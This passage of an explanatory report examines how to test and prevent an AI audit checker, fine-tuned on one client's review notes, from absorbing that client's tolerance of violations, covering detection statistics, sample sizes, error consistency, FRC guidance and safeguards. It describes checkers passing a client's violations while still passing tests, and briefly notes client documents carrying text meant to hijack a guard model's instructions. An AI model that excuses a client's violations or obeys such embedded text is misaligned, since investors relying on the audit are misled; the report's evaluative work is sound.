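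If a detection or false-alarm rate is exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the number flagged and one case to the total.

Accuracy alone can't separate these failures. On one benchmark, Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called a tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models were also given a written account of the checks supposedly behind each recommendation. As that account grew more detailed, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity didn't fall, but the models rejected 60% of the good recommendations instead of 39%.

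These formulas can mislead if the evaluator pools all the violations. In the hypothetical test of 1,000 entries near the start, the checker with norm absorption flagged 20% of early sales, 80% of other violations and 6% of acceptable entries. The base checker flagged 80% of both kinds of violation and 20% of acceptable entries. Between the base checker and the one with norm absorption, the pooled *d′* barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.71, while *c* rises from 0 to 0.70, which looks like a harmless change of threshold. But *d′* falls from 1.68 to 0.71 for early sales and rises from 1.68 to 2.40 for other violations. An evaluator therefore has to calculate *d′* separately for each type of violation, especially the types that the client tolerates.

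Even then, the false-alarm rate needs to be measured on the twins, because the adapted checker might demand more evidence only for pre-order sales. If it flagged 20% of early sales and about 0.6% of their acceptable twins, *d′* for pre-order sales would be unchanged, and a lower threshold for that type alone would restore detection.

The equal-spread assumption also affects the diagnosis. Suppose the evidence for violations varies twice as much as the evidence for acceptable entries. A checker that cut false alarms from 10% to 3% only by moving its threshold would still catch about 71% of violations. A fall to 60% would include some real loss of discrimination, although the simple formula shows none. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of *d′* that allows for unequal spread. It also suggests AUC (here, the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random acceptable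 entry), which requires no assumption about the distributions. AUC requires a graded score from the checker, such as the probability it gives to "exception", not just a verdict.

An investor who relies on the audit has reason to see a change of threshold as a loss of independence, since the checker in the second row misses twice as many violations as before. If the threshold rose only for the retailer, the checker would need more evidence to flag this client than to flag others, which is close to what the rules on familiarity are meant to prevent. If it rose for every company, the change might be a defensible trade-off between misses and false alarms. Chen and colleagues recommend weighing the two explicitly. In 1,000 entries with 50 violations, the second-row checker misses ten more violations than the base checker and raises about 67 fewer false alarms. That is a good trade only if a missed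 violation does less harm than about seven false alarms, which seems unlikely for any material violation.

Training can change a model's threshold without changing much else. Dong and colleagues made copies of four models more willing to act by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. All four became more willing to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity, although the data for two of them are consistent with a modest change. The new threshold carried over to six other benchmarks. When the researchers trained the models on correct answers instead, sensitivity rose sharply on the researchers' own questions, but the gain did not carry over.

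If checkers behave in the same way, a general tendency to pass entries could carry over to other companies' records more easily than anything else the checker learned from the retailer. The matched cases would then show a loss too, and subtracting that loss would remove the tendency's effect from the result. So the firm should report the full 20-point fall alongside the 18-point difference.

A checker may also prefer the words "no exception" after reading them thousands of times. Dong and colleagues separated this habit from real reluctance to act by reversing their questions, so that "no" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "no". An evaluator could similarly ask the checker both "Should the auditor query this entry?" and "Can the auditor pass this entry?"

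### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the firm wants to be able to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. With the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a fall that size (80% power), the standard approximation for two independent samples is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.8(0.2)+0.7(0.3)\big]}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx 290$$

violations for each version of the checker.

The firm can test both versions on the same violations, which reduces the number it needs. The test then depends on the cases where the two disagree. If 12% of all the violations are caught only by the base checker and 2% only by the adapted one, about 108 violations are enough. If the two versions make unrelated mistakes, pairing reduces the number much less, and the firm would need nearly 300 violations, though it could still use the same ones for both.

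Client-specific loss is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences. With 100 independent cases for each version at each company, the 95% confidence interval around the 18-point loss would run from about 1 to 35 points. If both versions checked the same cases, the firm might need about 165 cases from each company to detect a client-specific loss of ten points, assuming the versions disagree on 14% of the retailer's cases and 8% of the others.

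A firm rarely knows the rate of disagreement in advance, and a small pilot can be a poor guide. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compares a specialised model with general ones, much as a firm would compare an adapted checker with its base. From a pilot of 30 cases, the researchers calculated that they needed at least 156. They expected an 18-point difference in accuracy, but the disagreements they list (seven cases in one direction and four in the other) give a difference of only ten points. Detecting a ten-point difference at the strict significance level they used would require well over 400 cases.

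Showing that the adapted checker is safe is harder than finding a fault in it, because a small test may miss a real loss. The firm has to decide in advance how large a loss it could accept. If detection hasn't actually fallen, the firm would need about 790 independent violations for each version to show that it has fallen by no more than five percentage points, or about 200 violations given to both versions if they disagree on 8% of them. The firm presumably also wants to show that false alarms have fallen. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* calculates the power to show both results by multiplying the power of the two tests, so two tests with 80% power each have a 64% chance of both succeeding.

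Running 100 cases three times gives less information than running 300 separate cases, because repeated runs of a case are related. Seeded violations that share a contract template are also related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that allow for repeated and related items, and Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reports that the resulting standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. If a firm tested a hundred adapters and none had lost any independence, about five would still show a significant change by chance at the 5% level. When Chandrahas compared nine well-known models on a test with 14,042 questions and corrected for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

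### Errors that the checker shares with the client

Another approach is to measure whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the client's reviewers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of cases that two judges both get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their accuracies. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share would be

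$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and error consistency is the excess over that, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose that, by the outside standard, the retailer's reviewers were right on 70 of 100 test cases, and the base and adapted checkers were each right on 80.

| Checker | Accuracy | Errors shared with the reviewers (of 20) | Agreement with the reviewers | Error consistency |
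|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 6 | 62% | 0 |
| Adapted | 80% | 16 | 82% | 0.53 |

The two checkers are equally accurate, but most of the adapted one's errors are now on cases the reviewers also got wrong. Goel and colleagues also propose a version of the measure that uses the models' probabilities, which would show a checker becoming less sure about early sales before its verdicts change.

Without the answer key, the rise in agreement from 62% to 82% can't show whether the checker became less independent. If a second client's reviewers were right 95% of the time, and a checker improved from 80% to 95% accuracy with errors unrelated to theirs, agreement would rise from 77% to 90.5% while error consistency stayed at zero. The checker would agree more with the client because both were usually right. The firm needs outside labels to distinguish learning from copying, although agreement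 is a tempting measure because it can be computed from the client's files alone.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that error consistency cannot reach 1 when the two judges' accuracies differ. Even if all 20 of the adapted checker's errors were also the reviewers' errors, the score would be only 0.74, because the reviewers made 30. Klein, Meven and colleagues recommend choosing cases so that the reference judge, here the retailer's reviewers, is right exactly half the time. Under a simple model in which the checker either copies an answer or decides independently, the score then equals the share of the reviewers' answers that it copied. The measure is also noisy, with a 95% interval still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases.

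A high score doesn't show that the checker learned its mistakes from the client. Some cases are hard for everyone, and models make many of the same errors even when they haven't been trained on the same client's data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists several possible causes for the errors that two kinds of judge shared, including overly literal reading and common training data, and concludes that its data can't be used to distinguish between them.

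The useful figure is the change in score from the base checker to the adapted one, rather than the adapted checker's score alone. An evaluator can also calculate this change against another client's reviewers. If the adapted checker's errors become more like those of the retailer's reviewers but not those of the other client's, difficult cases probably don't explain the change.

Shared errors are also a reason not to let a panel of language models write the answer key. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models gave the wrong answer on about 5% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On such items, a key written by models could contain the same mistake as the checker, and the test would then count that mistake as correct.

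### What the test can miss

The most serious gap is violations that nobody thought to seed. Firms are likely to model their seeds on violations that auditors have caught before, which are the kinds auditors notice. Monti and colleagues describe the same bias in medicine, where a study that counts only biopsied patients leaves out everyone whose scan looked harmless. Screening studies partly correct for this by following up patients with negative results. An audit firm could read the contracts for a random sample of entries that neither checker flagged. If 300 such entries contained no violations, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 97 violations among 9,700 unflagged entries.

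The seeded errors may also be too easy to catch. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models were always shown the review that exposed each error, and every model caught more than 94% of the errors under every condition. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a concealed error. A test of the retailer's checker would have the same weakness if every seeded sale came with a contract that plainly said the customer had no control of the goods. Real early sales come with ambiguous clauses and a memo from the finance department that supports recording the sale early.

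Seeds might look artificial in other ways, and a checker could then flag them for the wrong reason. Dong and colleagues tested for this by training a simple classifier on the wording of their questions, and it did no better than chance on situations with unfamiliar tools. If a similar classifier could pick out the retailer's seeded sales without using the facts about control, the firm would need to rewrite the seeds.

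Some cases have no agreed answer. Applying IFRS 15 takes judgement, and two competent accountants may disagree about when control of a made-to-order sofa passes to the customer. Studies of diagnostic accuracy leave out uncertain cases, and Monti and colleagues say that researchers should still report how many there were. A test of independence can also use the disputed cases to check whether adaptation moves the checker towards the retailer's reading. Suppose the base checker sides with the retailer in half of them and the adapted checker does so in three-quarters. Neither is wrong in any single case, but an investor would worry about an auditor who settled most disputed cases in the client's favour.

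General-purpose searches for damage from fine-tuning are not yet a good substitute for seeded cases. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI investigator the training data and access to each model before and after fine-tuning, but subtle, unintended damage from harmless data was still hard to identify. Accuracy tests also cannot establish independence in appearance.

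### Certification testing in the UK guidance

The FRC's March 2026 guidance on certifying AI tools would allow a test like this but doesn't describe one. It suggests that firms test a tool on expected uses, edge cases, a diverse range of cases and known potential problems, such as overconfidence or a model's known biases. A firm concerned about norm absorption could treat it as a known potential problem. The guidance also says that certification may include evaluating whether the fine-tuning data suit their purpose, which would be a reason to read the retailer's review notes before the checker trains on them.

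The main difference is that certification tests whether a tool's outputs are good enough for a particular use. The FRC doesn't suggest comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, or one client's cases with matched cases from elsewhere. The adapted checker might catch 60% of early sales and 80% of everything else, and a firm could reasonably judge that adequate overall without learning that the base checker caught 80% of both.

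The FRC also expects many of the tests to be qualitative, with structured criteria to limit bias, and leaves the acceptable level of error to professional judgement. This approach suits a tool that summarises board minutes, but a checker's verdicts are easier to count. A reviewer who read 30 of its explanations would probably find most of them sensible and miss an 18-point fall.

In a closer example from the guidance, a hypothetical firm builds a tool that reads revenue contracts and selects the riskier ones for testing. The firm tests the tool on contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and with each of the risk indicators. It also includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person. Because nobody reviews the tool's classification of every contract, the FRC treats its performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance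 in use. That reasoning applies to the retailer's checker only if the firm tests the adapter that the audit team will use, on cases that contain the retailer's name and codes.

The guidance gives several reasons to recertify a tool, including the passing of time and updates that materially change its performance. Retraining the retailer's adapter each year on the latest review notes could well be such an update, and the firm would have to rerun the seeded cases to find out. It should compare each new adapter with the original base checker. If it compared each one only with the previous year's, a loss of four points a year might never look large enough to matter, although it would add up to 20 points in five years.

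Firms may also release a tool to a few teams before full certification, and the FRC notes that those teams often carry out the ordinary audit procedures in full alongside it. If an adapted checker were tried out this way, auditors who tested the retailer's revenue without seeing the checker's verdicts might find real violations that it had passed, including kinds that the seeded cases didn't cover.

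## How can a checker learn about a client without learning to excuse it?

An audit firm can give a checker facts about the client without training it on anyone's verdicts, and supply the outside standard on every run. If the firm still wants to fine-tune, it can add violations labelled by outsiders, go back to the base checker each year, and run a second checker that has never trained on the client's data. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on ledgers and guard models, but nobody appears to have tested one on a checker adapted to a real client, using an answer key from outside the client's files.

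### What adaptation gains

International Standard on Auditing 315 requires auditors to understand a company's business, industry and controls before they assess where its accounts might be wrong. The FRC expects whoever reviews an AI tool's output to compare it with their own understanding of the company. A checker with no information about the retailer would query the supplier rebate every March. Reviewers who dismiss the same alert every year may start dismissing other alerts without reading them.

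*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) shows how many false alarms a checker can raise. The researchers ran a standard set of fixed audit rules on 5,000 synthetic ledger postings, 50 of them anomalous. The rules caught all 50 but also flagged 942 acceptable postings, which would take one person two working weeks to review at five minutes each. Mistral 8B, a small language model that the researchers prompted but did not train, caught 48 with only 12 false alarms. GPT-5-mini caught all 50 but raised 466 false alarms, so a newer or better-known model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

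Training on one community's or institution's data can bring large gains. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned small language models on comments from 15 Reddit communities. On average, the small models had 11.5% higher accuracy and a 25.7% higher detection rate than much larger untuned models. Putting examples in the larger models' prompts helped only slightly. But unlike a client, Reddit's moderators set their own standard.

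*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses to find "money mules", customers whose accounts help to launder stolen money. The bank's old threshold rules produced 211 alerts a month, of which analysts confirmed 61%. The new model, trained on the bank's own customers, produced 302, of which they confirmed 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 a month to 269, and false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. But the bank's own analysts did the confirming, and the share of alerts they confirm doesn't measure how many mules the model missed.

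Gronewald and colleagues studied what happens when an auditor's reviews become training data by retraining a detector after every 25 simulated reviews, using the correct label for each reviewed entry. On the public ledger, 100 reviews found 68.3 anomalies on average, compared with 40.0 without retraining. However, the average number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, and four types never appeared among the reviewed entries. Lenient reviewers can't explain this narrow coverage, since every label was correct. The reviewed entries came from the top of the detector's own ranking, so the labels mainly helped it find more anomalies of the types it was already finding.

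### The options compared

The first two options below can replace fine-tuning on client data. The other three make fine-tuning safer or detect the problems it causes.

| Option | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client facts in the prompt | What the checker reads | Finding the right documents and keeping them current | Tested on a real ledger, but with a client-verified answer key |
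| Written standard in the prompt | The rule the checker applies | Slower checks | Tested on guard models with safety rules, not accounting rules |
| Independently labelled violations in the training data | What the checker learns | Expert labelling, and perhaps more false alarms | Tested on chat models and a guard model, not with client data |
| Yearly restart from the base checker | Where training begins | Retraining and retesting | Proposal by analogy with auditor rotation |
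| Second checker without client training | Which entries a person sees | A second run and extra reviews | Proposal by analogy with panels of models |

### Client facts in the prompt

The FRC's view is that tools or better prompts may often be preferable to fine-tuning, which seems right for facts about a single client. A checker can't work out from general knowledge that a credit in March is a rebate, but it can read the rebate agreement if a retrieval component supplies it.

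Kadir and colleagues again ran the closest test on ledgers. They added statistics about the ledger to the prompt, such as typical amounts and how often each user posted, along with the output of an isolation forest. With both in the prompt, the language model Gemma 7B caught 256 of 329 anomalies in a real company's ledger and raised 32 false alarms. Without the isolation forest's output, the model's false alarms rose to 1,973. When the researchers also removed the statistics, it caught only 71 anomalies.

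So client information in a prompt can make a very large difference without any training. But the labels for this ledger came from rule-based tests that the client had verified, so the experiment provides no evidence about violations that the client tolerates. The statistics could even cause a problem, because if three-quarters of the retailer's sales are booked early, a prompt that gives the usual gap between booking and dispatch will make early sales look typical. Contracts and delivery records seem safer, because they describe the individual sale.

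Some evidence goes against the FRC's preference. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine worked significantly better than retrieving passages from textbooks. Retrieval didn't significantly help either the general model or the fine-tuned one. This supports training a small checker on accounting, though not necessarily on the retailer's data. A firm could fine-tune the checker on independently labelled cases from many companies and still leave each client's facts in the prompt.

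Retrieval can also go wrong, as in the FRC's example of last year's outdated memo. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about outdated documents that override answers a model would otherwise get right. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for the same problem, includes a prompt that tells the model to go by the documents' timestamps.

Timestamps would help with a memo that used to be true, but not with the retailer's memo in favour of early booking. That memo was wrong when it was written, and this year's version may have a new date and a partner's initials. A firm could keep such memos out of the document store, or store only the facts from them. It could also have the checker judge disputed entries with and without the memo, and have a person read the memo whenever the verdict changes.

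A middle course is to train the checker to read documents instead of training it on past verdicts. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a method called RAFT. Its training examples mix the passage that contains the answer with irrelevant ones, and some leave out the right passage so that the model learns not to invent an answer. For the retailer, the training questions could be about who bears the risk of loss under a contract. The answer is in the contract, so an outsider can check the label without asking the finance department.

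### The standard in the prompt

A checker that receives the written standard each time doesn't have to infer it from the client's past decisions. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two downloadable guard models that work this way. The user supplies a policy and some content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. Revenue recognition fits reasonably well the conditions under which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models: the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are few, and good explanations matter more than speed.

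In OpenAI's hardest test, a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, and one mistake on any policy counted as a failure. The larger guard succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI trained it from. The measure is strict, but an auditor would still want a person to look at the results.

Later guards are faster. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the bank Capital One to decide for each policy whether it needs to reason at length. On policies from categories it had not seen in training, it had an F1 score of 88.2% and took 7.5 seconds per example. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 86.7% in 8.1 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting, but only 77.7% in 63 seconds at its highest, so more reasoning doesn't always help. An ordinary 26-billion-parameter Gemma model with no guard training scored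 88.8% in 3.9 seconds, so an audit firm may not need a specialised guard.

A model may not use a rule it is given. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with texts that broke a policy, deleting only the broken rule from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to follow supplied policies, did so only 36% of the time. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

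Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training eroded the guard's ability to reason about policies. That may be true, but they compared different models rather than one model before and after training. Their deletion test would still be useful to an auditor. If a checker flags a sale as recorded too early under IFRS 15, it should stop flagging it when the auditor removes the rule on control from the prompt. A checker that passes the sale with or without the rule is using some other standard, possibly one learned from its training on the client.

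These experiments used safety rules, most of which are much shorter than an accounting standard. A separate guard, also called AdaGuard, handles long policies fairly well. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that on policies with 51 to 100 rules, the guard was 88.4% accurate and identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.2% of cases. It is still unknown whether such a model could make the judgements that IFRS 15 requires.

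OpenAI also acknowledges that its guards are slow and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform them. To deal with the slowness, it uses a smaller, faster classifier to choose which content the guards examine. That would be dangerous here if the fast classifier had been trained on the retailer's review notes, because the early sales might never reach the model that is given the standard.

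The client's documents could also contain text written to override the policy. In OpenAI's chat tests, the smaller guard resisted attempts to hijack its instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its parent model. OpenAI considers this less important for a tool meant for internal use, but an audit firm's internal tool reads documents written by the company it is checking.

### Independently labelled violations in the training data

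Small reminders of an old ability can have a large effect, as the experiments on forgetting showed. In *Lost in Refusal*, a more recent test of their downsides, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual chat model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, while the change in English was too small to detect. Three native speakers who didn't know which version had produced each answer also found a rise in Korean, but it was about 40% to 75% as large as the guard model's.

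The researchers then added five copies each of 47 of the original model's own refusals to the training data. This reduced the Korean rise more than SafeGrad did, a method that adjusts each training step to avoid conflict with the old behaviour. But the model also refused more harmless requests. Similarly, a checker might again raise the false alarms that the firm had fine-tuned it to remove. The added refusals also came from the same collection as the test requests, so they may protect less well against unfamiliar requests.

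Norm absorption is harder to counter in this way than forgetting. Suppose the training data contain 300 of the retailer's early sales marked acceptable and 100 early sales from other companies marked as violations. If the classifier couldn't tell the companies apart, it would learn to give every early sale a 25% chance of being a violation. If it could, it would learn to flag early sales everywhere except at the retailer, and would still pass any test that used other companies' records.

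The added violations must therefore look like the retailer's own entries. Independent accountants could correct the labels on a sample of its past sales, or the firm could write seeded violations for training and keep a separate set for testing. The penalty Hossain and colleagues used to protect a guard's internal states also needs relevant examples.

The number of examples matters too, at least for anomaly detectors. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found in simulations that methods using labelled anomalies became the better choice only once about 20 to 50 were available. A language model already trained on some accounting material may need fewer, but a firm covering a dozen kinds of violation will probably need to label hundreds of entries.

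### Starting again from the base checker

If a firm trains each year's adapter on top of the last one, small losses of independence can build up. Training each new adapter from the base checker removes what the old one learned, except for what is still in the training data. Retraining an adapter takes little compute, but testing the new one takes substantial work. The FRC recommends version control but doesn't suggest a yearly restart.

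Restarting from the base checker won't help much if the old checker shaped the new labels. Suppose the base checker flags 80% of early sales, reviewers uphold two-thirds of those flags, and the firm records everything else as acceptable. The records then show 53% of early sales as violations. Each year, the firm fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base checker on the latest records. If next year's checker flags 53% of early sales and reviewers again uphold two-thirds, the recorded share falls to 36%, then to 24% the year after if the pattern continues.

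To keep the checker from learning to excuse the client, the firm needs labels that don't depend on last year's checker. Reviewers could examine a random sample of unflagged entries, or they could review the base checker's flags alongside the adapted checker's. In either case, they would still have to judge the entries by the contracts. Restarting training on the same old notes is rather like bringing in a new audit partner who reads the old working papers and agrees with them, and research on partner rotation gives little reason to expect that to help much.

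### A second checker without client training

The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, or having several attempt the same task, because different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one can catch what another misses. It adds that even the same model can usefully review its own output if the prompt sets different priorities. That last suggestion looks weak against norm absorption, since both runs would use the same adapted weights.

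The easiest second checker to get is the base checker, which the firm already has if it uses LoRA. Deciding what to do when the two disagree is harder. In the hypothetical test of 1,000 entries from the start, the base checker raised 230 flags and the checker with norm absorption raised 85. If the base checker flagged everything that the adapted one did, they disagree on 145 entries, of which 12 are early sales and 133 are acceptable. Reviewing all 145 would bring back every false alarm that adaptation had removed.

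Reviewing a random sample of the disagreements takes much less work. If a person reviews 30 of the 145, the chance of finding at least one early sale is about 95%. The audit team would review 115 entries instead of 230, and one confirmed early sale would be a reason to look for others like it. The sample would not reveal the four early sales that the base checker also missed.

A model from another developer might catch some of those, but probably fewer than its different origin suggests, because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated. It should also judge the entries before it sees the adapted checker's explanations. In the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues, the guard flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests. The guard may have been reacting partly to the model's writing style.

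### Who controls the data, labels and versions

The retailer's staff know why their entries look as they do, so the firm needs their explanations, but not their judgments about compliance. Finance staff could supply the rebate agreement and explain what it covers, and someone outside the audit team could decide whether the entry complies with IFRS 15. That person should also choose which records go into training, because a client that can leave out awkward contracts can influence the result even if every remaining label is correct.

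OCBC's system shows how hard it is to get fully independent labels. Some of the customers labelled as mules were subject to police seizure orders, which the bank doesn't control. But the customers treated as innocent were those the bank's own analysts had cleared and those nobody had labelled. If the analysts were lenient towards some kind of customer, the "innocent" labels would reflect it, and the police orders would correct only part of it. An audit firm has the same problem. Regulators' findings and corrected accounts can confirm some violations, but hardly anyone outside the firm confirms that an entry was fine. Independent reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on entries marked "no exception", including a random sample that no checker selected.

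Someone who gains nothing from fewer alerts should approve each version of the checker. That rules out the client and probably the audit team, whose hours depend on the number of false alarms. In a large firm, the natural choice is a technical group at head office, provided it sees the version's results for each type of violation next to the base checker's. The audit partner would still decide whether to rely on the output. These are proposals by analogy with the rules for human auditors and with the Gujarat experiment, where changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made their reports much more accurate. Nobody has compared ways of dividing these jobs for an AI checker.

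Smaller firms may not have such a group. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics, says that smaller firms will rely heavily on outside providers and that the guidance doesn't cover this in enough detail. Daniel Clark, who chairs its technology board, says that most AI tools in auditing are features added to existing products. A firm that buys its checker this way would need to ask the vendor whether it trains the tool on clients' records or on the alerts users dismiss, and insist on notice before any update. Without that notice, a version the firm hasn't approved might end up checking the retailer's sales.
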